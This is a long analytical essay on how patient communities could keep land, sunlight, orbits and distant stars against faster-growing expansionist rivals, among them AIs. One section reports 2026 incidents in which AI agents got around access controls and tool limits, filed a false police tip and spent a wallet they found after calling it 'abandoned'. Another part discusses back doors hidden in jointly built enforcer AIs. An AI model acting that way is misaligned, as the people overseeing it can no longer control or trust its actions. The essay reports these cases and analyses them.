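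Several readers disliked the comparison with Arnault. One noted that he has given away roughly $100 million, so a prediction that he would spare a little for others would have been right. Another answered that he chooses the causes he gives to, and that humanity is not an obvious choice for an AI. A reader of *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* objected that humans would be asking to keep something they already have, which is easier to agree to than giving them something new. This is a good argument for a patient actor to make to human expansionists, who may feel that they would be taking something, but it is less persuasive with an AI that has no such feeling.

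Someone else distinguished caring a little from caring enough, since an AI might be willing to pay only $1 to keep humans alive when doing so costs $77. One reader also thought an AI might spare its creators to look trustworthy to other powerful AIs it could meet later, much as Assadi expects AIs to respect property so that others will respect theirs.

Other readers argued over whether AIs would respect human property at all. Even an AI that respected every deed on Earth could block sunlight from reaching the land, because existing law gives a landowner no clear claim against collectors 90 million kilometres away.

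### Debris and crowded orbits

A patient actor that plans to leave Earth in a century will need a safe path through the satellites and debris in orbit. Collisions between satellites make fragments, which can cause more collisions. If fragments form faster than they fall back to Earth, the collisions can become self-sustaining, which engineers call Kessler syndrome.

Fin Moorhouse's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (Forethought, 2025) makes a rough estimate of whether debris could close off access to space. He multiplied the density of dangerous fragments by the rocket's size, its speed relative to them and the time it spends crossing the crowded region, which is only about eight minutes. He estimated that one launch in 2 million would suffer a fatal hit at present.

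He then considered a very bad accident in which satellites break up, collisions grind the fragments down to the most dangerous sizes, and companies launch far more than they do today, until space is 500,000 times as dangerous for a rocket. A rocket would then suffer an average of 0.25 fatal hits per launch, so it would have a 78% chance of getting through. An owner would need about 1.28 launches for each success, so reaching space would cost about 28% more.

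The same debris would make low orbits almost useless for anything staying in them. Moorhouse estimates that an ordinary satellite would now last between 1,000 and 10,000 years before a fatal hit. If that risk rose 500,000-fold, it would last between 18 hours and a week. A patient state could still send ships to Mars, but it would lose the satellites it uses to forecast weather and warn of missiles.

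Moorhouse thinks Kessler syndrome is more likely than not within ten years of an industrial explosion if operators keep ignoring disposal rules and nobody gets much better at avoiding or removing debris. He estimates that a million tons of debris, in the worst mix of sizes and altitudes, could stop conventional launches unless rockets had better shields. That is nearly 70 times the mass now in orbit. Because blocking launches this way would be hard to hide, he expects monitoring agreements to be feasible.

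Companies already want to put far more in orbit. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would run AI on solar power. In its filing, SpaceX described the project as "a first step" towards a civilisation that can use the Sun's full power (Fortune, 2026). A month earlier, Chinese organisations had filed plans with the International Telecommunication Union for about 200,000 satellites. Applicants often request many more satellites than they eventually launch, so these numbers are best read as upper limits.

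Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Seeks FCC Approval For One Million Satellites in Space* (2026) puts the number of satellites then in orbit at 16,910. With a million more, there would be about 60 times as many satellites and 3,600 times as many pairs that could collide. Collisions would rise far less than that because satellites can steer around one another, but operators would have far more near misses to manage. SpaceX wants to use orbits between 500 and 2,000 km up, according to ISS Tracker's *SpaceX files plans for million-satellite orbital data center constellation*. Debris near the bottom of that range usually falls within years or decades, but debris near the top can stay up for many centuries.

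Scientists quoted in Nation Thailand's *SpaceX seeks FCC nod for up to 1 million orbital AI* (2026) warned that the project could also disrupt astronomy. Satellites reflect sunlight and leave bright streaks across telescope images. Communities that value a dark sky have no property right in it.

Old satellites also leave material in the atmosphere when they burn up. If each of the million burned up after five years, about 550 would do so every day. At a tonne each, they would bring in 200,000 tonnes of material a year, probably several times as much as meteors do. Researchers who sampled the stratosphere in 2023 found metals from spacecraft in about a tenth of the larger sulphuric acid particles there. Nobody yet knows how much harm this does, but aluminium from satellites could damage the ozone layer.

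### Suing the neighbour

Property law has a remedy for harms that involve no trespass. Under the common law of nuisance, owners can sue a neighbour whose smoke, noise or smell unreasonably interferes with the use of their land. The court may order the neighbour to stop or pay damages.

A court may prefer to order payment when stopping the harm would be expensive. In 1970 New York's highest court agreed that a cement plant near Albany was a nuisance, but let it keep running if it paid its neighbours for the permanent damage, which a lower court had put at $185,000. The plant represented an investment of more than $45 million. A court that applied the same reasoning to a swarm worth a million times as much as the land it shaded might set a price for the land and let construction continue. The owners would get the land's market value, which would be of little help if they wanted to stay.

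Nuisance law also works best when there is one obvious culprit. Suppose 12,000 companies each add 0.1 TW of heat. Together they warm Earth by 0.7°C, but each can truthfully say that its heat raises the temperature by less than a ten-thousandth of a degree. A court order stopping only one of them would make no noticeable difference to the victim.

Courts could instead make each company pay its share. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer whose home lies below a swollen glacial lake, sued the German energy company RWE for 0.47% of the cost of flood protection, to match its estimated share of industrial greenhouse gas emissions. In May 2025 a German court accepted that a large emitter could be liable in principle, but rejected his claim because the risk to his own house was too small. The case took nine and a half years. Energy use that doubled every year would grow about 700-fold in that time.

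Money can't bring back an extinct species or an ocean that has escaped into space. To prevent such harms, owners would need a court to stop the work before the damage happened, when they could offer only forecasts. With exponential growth, the court would have to believe the forecast very early. A swarm that intercepts 1% of the Sun's light and doubles every year will intercept all of it in less than seven years.

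### Bargaining over the harm

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people can often settle spillovers by bargaining. If the law is clear about who has which right, and bargaining costs nothing, the parties should reach the most valuable outcome whoever holds the right, with the assignment of the right determining only who pays whom.

Suppose blocking a community's sunlight would earn an expansionist 100, and the community wouldn't give up the light for less than 400. If the community has a right to light, the expansionist can't offer enough to buy it. If the expansionist has a right to block the light, the community can pay more than 100 to prevent that. By Coase's reasoning, the community keeps its light in both cases.

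But suppose the community owns only 60. If it has the right to light, it keeps the light, because it would refuse even 400 for it. If it doesn't have the right, it loses the light because it can't pay 100. A patient actor's share of wealth is likely to shrink as its rivals grow, so whether the law gives it the right matters a great deal to that actor. If income came entirely from captured sunlight, a community with 0.1% of all income could pay for a gap that moved with Earth, which costs 0.0014%, but not for the permanent band, which costs 0.74%.

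Coase knew that bargaining always takes time, effort or money, and much of his argument was about the consequences. Two neighbours can negotiate directly, but 8 billion people can't each sign a contract with every company that heats the planet. If all of them must agree, any one can hold out for a huge payment. If they have to raise money to stop the harm, each may hope the others will pay. A rival with the right to cause harm can also threaten to do so just to be paid not to, much like the player in Wei Dai's game who wins everything without pressing the button.

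Even a signed bargain faces the commitment problem, because a stronger expansionist could take the community's money and build the swarm anyway.

### Harm that crosses borders

Governments have occasionally handled spillovers well. From the 1920s, sulphur dioxide from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged crops and forests across the border in Washington State. Canada and the US agreed to let an international tribunal decide the dispute. In its final award, in 1941, the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or allow others to use it, in a way that causes serious injury from fumes in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. Canada had to pay, and the tribunal limited the smelter's fumes.

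That is close to what a patient state would want. But the tribunal had one smelter and one valley to study, and two friendly governments had agreed to obey it. The injured side was also the stronger country. Waste heat from thousands of companies in dozens of countries would be much harder to trace, and a state that expected to lose could refuse arbitration.

Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a state that launches an object into space must pay for any damage the object does on the ground or to aircraft in flight, even if nobody was at fault. But for damage to another country's spacecraft in orbit, the victim has to prove fault. According to Forethought, more than 95% of fatal collisions involve fragments between about a millimetre and a centimetre across. These are too small to track, so the victim usually won't know whose fragment it was.

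Even an identified culprit may not pay. In 2009 a dead Russian satellite destroyed a working American one, and neither government made a public claim under the convention. The convention covers injury to people and damage to property, so it is doubtful whether it applies to shade, bright skies or pollution in the upper air.

The one well-known claim under the Liability Convention followed the crash of Cosmos 954, a Soviet spy satellite with a nuclear reactor. It broke up over northern Canada in January 1978 and scattered radioactive debris over a huge area. Canada spent nearly C$14 million on the search and clean-up, and claimed about C$6 million. In 1981 the Soviet Union paid C$3 million without accepting legal liability. Canada recovered about a fifth of its costs, even though the debris came from one object with one owner and was lying on the ground.

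A patient community without its own state couldn't have made that claim, because only governments can use the convention. If the two governments can't agree within a year, either can ask for a commission to decide, but its decision is binding only if both have agreed to that.

Powerful defendants can ignore courts as well. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to stop French nuclear tests in the Pacific, which were spreading radioactive fallout. The court ordered France to avoid tests that caused fallout on either country's territory while the case was pending. France refused to take part in the case and kept testing in the atmosphere that year and the next. It then announced that it would move its tests underground, and the court decided there was nothing left to rule on. Public pressure probably helped end the atmospheric tests, but France chose when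 to stop them.

The same court said in a 2025 advisory opinion that states have a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that each state remains responsible even when many contribute to the harm. This answers the 12,000 companies' excuse, at least for governments. But the opinion isn't binding, and a victim would still need to bring a government before a court and then make it obey the ruling.

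Patient actors would do better with physical limits that governments set before anyone builds: a cap on waste heat, a guaranteed minimum of daylight, and a deposit from each satellite owner that pays for removing its debris. Inspectors can check all three without tracing an injury to its source. Shares of a heat cap could become a kind of property. If governments capped the world's waste heat at 1,200 TW and divided the allowance equally between two actors, a patient one that used 10 TW could lease out its remaining 590 TW.

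The limits would have to cover everyone. If a single country refused to join and doubled its power use every year, starting from 1 TW, it would reach 1,200 TW by itself in just over ten years.

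## Who would enforce titles over long times and distances

A cap on waste heat or a reserved share of the asteroids helps a patient actor only while someone enforces it. A community that wants a century to think needs enforcement to last longer than most governments have, and one that wants ten thousand years needs it to last longer than any government has. Over such periods, even a small yearly risk that enforcement will fail becomes serious.

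### How long owners have kept their property

Suppose an owner has a 0.5% chance each year of losing everything to expropriation. The owner then has a 61% chance of keeping its holding for a century, but less than a 1% chance of keeping it for a thousand years.

The 0.5% comes from *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, an essay for donors who may want to invest for the distant future. It quotes Philip Trammell, who took a quick look at foundations from roughly the past thousand years and very tentatively put their failure rate at 0.5% a year. His figure includes institutions that kept their money but drifted from their purpose, so the rate for expropriation alone should be lower. Of 23 major countries, only Russia and China expropriated owners nationwide between 1900 and 2018, a rate of 0.05% to 0.07% a year. The essay doubles the lower figure to allow for governments that single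 out particular owners, and says the resulting 0.1% is probably too high.

| Yearly risk of losing everything | Chance of lasting 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 0.7% | Practically none |

The choice of rate makes little difference over ten years but a very large one over a thousand. If the true rate is equally likely to be 0.05% or 0.5%, the chance of lasting a thousand years is about 31%, and nearly all of that chance comes from the case where the rate is 0.05%.

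Even the higher rate understates the losses of some owners. At the 2.2% a year that tribes lost under the Dawes Act, an owner would have about a tenth of its land left after a century. The national figures describe investors in large countries, most of whom could vote and had powerful people among their fellow investors.

Assuming a steady yearly risk of seizure can be misleading, as the history of England's monasteries shows. Many had held their land for four centuries when Henry VIII began closing them in 1536, and by 1540 he had closed about 800. An abbot who judged the danger from the previous hundred years would have thought it slight. Dividing an endowment among fifty monasteries would not have protected it, because the same king took them all.

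Henry VIII seized the monasteries' land through Acts of Parliament, and much of it soon passed to private buyers. Durham College in Oxford, where monks from Durham had studied, was among the institutions that lost their sites. The Crown granted the site to two men in 1553, and Sir Thomas Pope bought it from them two years later and founded a new college there, according to *Trinity College*, a history of its buildings. England had a Catholic queen by then, but the buyers of monastic land kept it. Their titles proved much safer than the monasteries' had been, which counts somewhat against the theory that seizing one group's property frightens other owners.

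Colleges did better than monasteries, and some profited from the monasteries' losses. Oxford Clarion's *Wolsey, Maxwell, and Morris* recounts how Henry VIII used part of his new wealth to refound Cardinal Wolsey's unfinished college as Christ Church in 1546. Merton College, which dates its incorporation to 1274, still exists. At a failure rate of 0.5% a year, about one foundation in 43 would have lasted that long, so a few famous survivors are consistent with a high rate of loss.

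Gaudiosi suggests in *The Influence of the Islamic Law of Waqf* that Merton College may have owed much to the waqf, an Islamic charitable trust. Islamic law treats a waqf as permanent, but rulers took many. The Ottoman sultan Mehmed II seized a large number in the fifteenth century to pay for his army, and his son gave many back. Muhammad Ali of Egypt took over endowed farmland in the early nineteenth century, and France seized foundations in Algeria after invading in 1830.

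An endowment can survive while its purpose changes. In the nineteenth century, Parliament rewrote the Oxford and Cambridge colleges' rules, opened them to non-Anglicans and freed them from duties to particular places, but let them keep their wealth. A patient actor wants to be able to change its own mind, so a change of purpose isn't always a loss, but it would be one if outsiders chose the new purpose.

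Owners can reduce the risk of losing everything by spreading their property across countries. If each country has an independent 0.5% yearly risk, holding property in ten countries instead of one cuts the chance of losing all of it within a century from 39% to about 1 in 11,000. The owner still loses 39% of the property on average. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* leaves partial losses out of its expropriation rate because good investment returns can make up for them. A commenter objected that twice the chance of losing half as much is about as bad for an owner, so a risk of losing half of everything shouldn't be ignored. The objection is stronger for land or a share of the frontier, which doesn't grow back.

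### A government above the owners

A shared government is the most familiar enforcer and often the most effective. It can hear disputes, send police, and make seizure unprofitable even when the thief is much richer than the victim. But the governments of Henry VIII, Russia and China seized property themselves, so someone has to restrain the enforcer too.

Governments have usually divided the job of enforcing titles among several bodies. Suppose a seizure needs the consent of a legislature, a court and an army, and each would consent in one year out of ten. If they decide independently, the yearly risk is 0.1%. If all three take the advice of the same AI system, the risk could be as high as 10%. An expansionist that controlled the system could decide what all three bodies did without removing any of them.

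A dominant state can protect weaker ones in much the same way, as the US did for Kuwait. This protection lasts only while the state stays dominant and willing to help. The state is also likely to be expansionist itself, since a power that stopped growing would eventually lose its dominance.

### Attack and defence between the stars

An owner that can defend itself doesn't need to trust an enforcer. The resources this takes depend on whether attack or defence is easier, which is unknown because nobody has fought a war in space. Within the solar system, distance offers little protection, because light travels from the Sun to the Earth in about eight minutes and a rival with far more energy could use lasers or missiles. Between stars, distance helps the defender in some ways and the attacker in others.

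The main argument for defence is that an invader has to carry everything it needs across several light years, while the defender can use a whole star's energy and material. The defender could also scatter dust in the path of a fast ship. At 90% of the speed of light, hitting a single gram of dust would release as much energy as a 28-kiloton bomb. An invader that wants to land has to slow down first, which takes more fuel and makes it easier to see.

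An attacker that only wants to destroy things doesn't need to slow down. The next table shows what a defender would face from a missile launched ten light years away, if it saw the launch as soon as the light arrived.

| Missile's speed, as a share of light speed | Flight time | Warning | Energy of each kilogram, in megatons of TNT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 years | 10 years | 3 |
| 90% | 11.1 years | 1.1 years | 28 |
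| 99% | 10.1 years | 37 days | 131 |

A planet can't change course to avoid an attack, so anyone can predict where it will be in ten years. Small habitats could scatter and keep changing course, so a civilisation that lived in millions of them would be much harder to kill than one that stayed on Earth. Bombardment would also destroy less of what the attacker wants than it does in most wars. An expansionist that wants a star's light and its planets' minerals would still have both after killing the inhabitants. The defender's best protection might therefore be a hidden force that could strike back.

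Even if defence is much easier than attack, it favours whoever is already there, which may not be the patient actor. Suppose a treaty gives a patient actor a star ten light years away, but it stays on Earth to think. If an expansionist settles there first, it gets the defender's advantages, and the rightful owner has to invade to take possession.

A distant court couldn't help quickly either. News of the seizure would take ten years to reach Earth, and a force travelling at half the speed of light would need another 20 years to get there. In those 30 years, an industry that doubled every year could grow a billionfold if it had enough material. A settler who discounts the future at 5% a year would treat a penalty of 100 in 30 years as a penalty of 23 today. Across the galaxy, a message and its reply could take 200,000 years.

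Enforcement over long distances would have to be local, and local enforcers might stop caring about a treaty that their ancestors signed on Earth. The expansion of the universe will eventually carry some galaxies so far apart that nobody could travel between them to enforce a title or to invade, so owners there would not need titles to protect them from outsiders.

### A balance among many owners

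Several owners of similar strength could also protect one another without a government, by combining against any owner that attacks. This is close to the world Assadi imagines, in which many AIs depend on the same property rules and none could overthrow the system alone.

Unequal growth can break the balance. Suppose the strongest owner has 30% of all resources and grows at 5% a year while the others grow at 2%. After about 29 years it will have half of all resources, and the others combined will no longer be able to outspend it. If defence is three times as effective as attack, they can hold out until it has three-quarters, about 67 years from the start.

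The balance can fail much earlier if nobody wants to do the enforcing. Suppose each of 20 other owners would lose 1 unit through greater insecurity if one robbery went unpunished, and stopping it would take 5 units in total. The 20 together would be 15 units better off by acting, but no single owner would give up 5 to save 1. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, the members of the League of Nations imposed sanctions but left out oil, and Italy annexed the country the next year. Kuwait fared better because one strong state was willing to lead, so it is as much a case of a dominant power as of a balance.

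Strong owners can also agree to divide a weak one, as Poland's neighbours did, and distance makes it harder for others to intervene. Over a long period, distance may do more harm by weakening the ties between owners. *The case for AI property rights* relies partly on strong and weak owners having long shared the same organisations, but settlers who spent a thousand years in another star system could become a separate society, even if their ancestors shared courts and companies with the patient actors who stayed behind.

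### Machines that keep agreements

AI could give weaker owners a new kind of enforcer. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors proposed that developers design AI agents to refuse illegal orders, at least in high-stakes work such as government. An agent would be loyal to the person or organisation it served, but only within the law. They contrast this with an "AI henchman", which would do whatever its owner wanted as long as it could get away with it.

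O'Keefe and his co-authors think programmers no longer need to translate a few laws into computer code, as earlier writers often imagined, because current models can read ordinary legal texts and reason about them. They want the law to impose duties directly on AI agents, which doesn't require giving those agents rights. Assadi, and Salib and Goldstein, would rely much more on rights, because they want AIs to have something to lose.

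Human soldiers and officials can refuse an order to drive families off their farms. Owners lose that protection when AI replaces those soldiers and officials, but law-following AI agents could restore it by refusing such orders too.

But an agent that follows the law also follows bad laws. If a legislature cancelled all titles to property left idle for 20 years, law-following agents would carry out the evictions. They would protect a patient owner better if they also followed a fixed treaty and refused orders that broke it, even after local law changed. Mistakes in such a treaty would be hard to correct, though. And in a star system where settlers make their own laws, law-following agents might do little more than carry out the settlers' wishes.

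Rivals could instead build an enforcer together, which Assadi calls a treaty bot. Each side would help design and check it, then give it enough power to punish whoever broke the agreement. Copies could travel with every ship, so nobody would have to wait ten years for a ruling from Earth. The copies could also compare themselves to detect errors, so their purpose might drift less than a college's has.

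Assadi doubts that a jointly designed enforcer would remove the commitment problem. It might contain a hidden back door, and the less sophisticated party might be unable to design its part or inspect the result properly.

Unequal skill at inspection is especially bad for patient actors. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a rival has planted a flaw. An inspector as skilled as the rival finds 90% of planted flaws, and a weaker one finds 30%. If neither finds anything, the skilled inspector can be 96% confident that the enforcer is sound, but the weaker one only 77%. In the earlier example of shifting power, the patient side would wait only if it was at least 82% confident in a treaty. The weaker inspector would therefore do better to attack while it still could, even if the enforcer was sound.

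A patient actor could hire a third party to inspect the enforcer, or insist on several enforcers from different builders. It would then need to know that the inspector or the other builders weren't working for its rival. A jointly built enforcer strong enough to restrain an expansionist would also be a dominant power, and a hidden flaw could let one side take control of it.

### What AI systems did with limits in 2026

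Developers have recently reported many cases in which AI agents exceeded their permissions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of cases. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal effects outside the company.

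Most of them were forms of what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a July case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site and indicated it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the message as spam, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

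In September, OpenAI began publishing similar cases under a voluntary scheme that it describes in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. It had published 19 by mid-October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one, an agent got past the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. The agent repeatedly questioned in its written reasoning whether this was ethical. Another AI, used to grade such work, did not consistently mark the behaviour as a problem.

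In the case closest to a patient owner's situation, an OpenAI model found a cryptocurrency wallet during a test and used it to make a payment, although the testers had not given it access. In its reasoning, the model considered whether it had permission, noted that anyone could steal the money, and concluded that the funds were "effectively abandoned". An expansionist's agents could reason the same way about an asteroid its owner had left alone for a century.

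We can't tell from these incidents how often AI agents break the law. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs when the UK's AI Security Institute tested its hacking ability. But the testers had asked it to break into a simulated network, given it internet access and switched off its usual safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found only four cases of serious unauthorised access. In most of those transcripts, though, the model had little opportunity to gain such access, and an earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four.

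The incidents are even weaker evidence about machines that don't exist yet. None of these models was a treaty enforcer, and none tried to take anyone's property permanently. The incidents do show that an agent can recognise a limit and then argue itself into crossing it, so understanding the law is not enough to make an AI follow it.

An enforcer would need to be far more reliable than this. If it made 1,000 important property decisions a year, it could break the rules in no more than about one in 200,000 to keep the yearly risk of a breach within 0.5%. People would also have to notice breaches quickly. OpenAI disclosed four June incidents in mid-October, and it had not learned of three of them until August or September.

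### What it costs to be left alone

If no enforcer is reliable, a patient owner needs some strength of its own. It may need less than its rival has, because it only has to make robbery unprofitable. Suppose it owns 100 units and spends some of them on defences, and an attacker has to spend *d* times as much to overcome them. The attacker gains whatever the owner didn't spend. The attacker has no reason to attack if it would spend at least as much as it would gain, which is true when the owner spends at least 100 / (1 + *d*).

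| Attacker's cost for each unit of defence | Defence needed if the attacker uses up all its force | Defence needed if it uses up only a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% of the holding | 91% |
| 3 | 25% | 77% |
| 10 | 9% | 50% |
| 100 | 1% | 9% |

The attacker's total wealth doesn't appear in the formula. A small owner with good defences could be safe beside a rival a million times as rich, as long as the rival wanted only the owner's property and wouldn't attack if it expected to lose more than it gained. An attacker would be much harder to deter if it could reuse most of its weapons on the next victim, or if it wanted to remove a possible threat.

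Technology matters more than wealth here. Suppose an attacker must at first spend ten times as much as the owner spends on defence, but progress halves the attacker's costs every ten years while the owner's defences stay the same. The share of its holding that the owner needs to spend on defence then rises from 9% to 44% in 30 years. To avoid this, the owner has to improve its defences about as fast as the attacker improves its weapons, even if it is content to let its share of the economy shrink.

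Switzerland is an encouraging example of an owner that stayed armed without trying to expand. In 1939 it called up about 430,000 soldiers from a population of roughly 4 million, and Germany never invaded. Belgium had relied on a treaty of neutrality in 1914, and German troops marched through the country. The Swiss army was probably not the only reason for the difference, since Switzerland also had mountains, as well as banks, factories and railway tunnels that Germany valued.

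Defence is also hard to combine with slow deliberation. If there are 37 days' warning of a missile, people may have time to vote on a response, but fighting at close range would leave only seconds. An actor that refuses to delegate broadly to AI might therefore have to delegate the use of its weapons, which is about the most dangerous authority it could hand over. Its rival would also see those weapons and might not believe they were only for defence.

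A patient owner on Earth could perhaps manage all this and still take its time over everything else. Keeping a distant star would demand more, because the owner would have to get guards there before anyone else arrived, even if it then took its time deciding what to do with the star.
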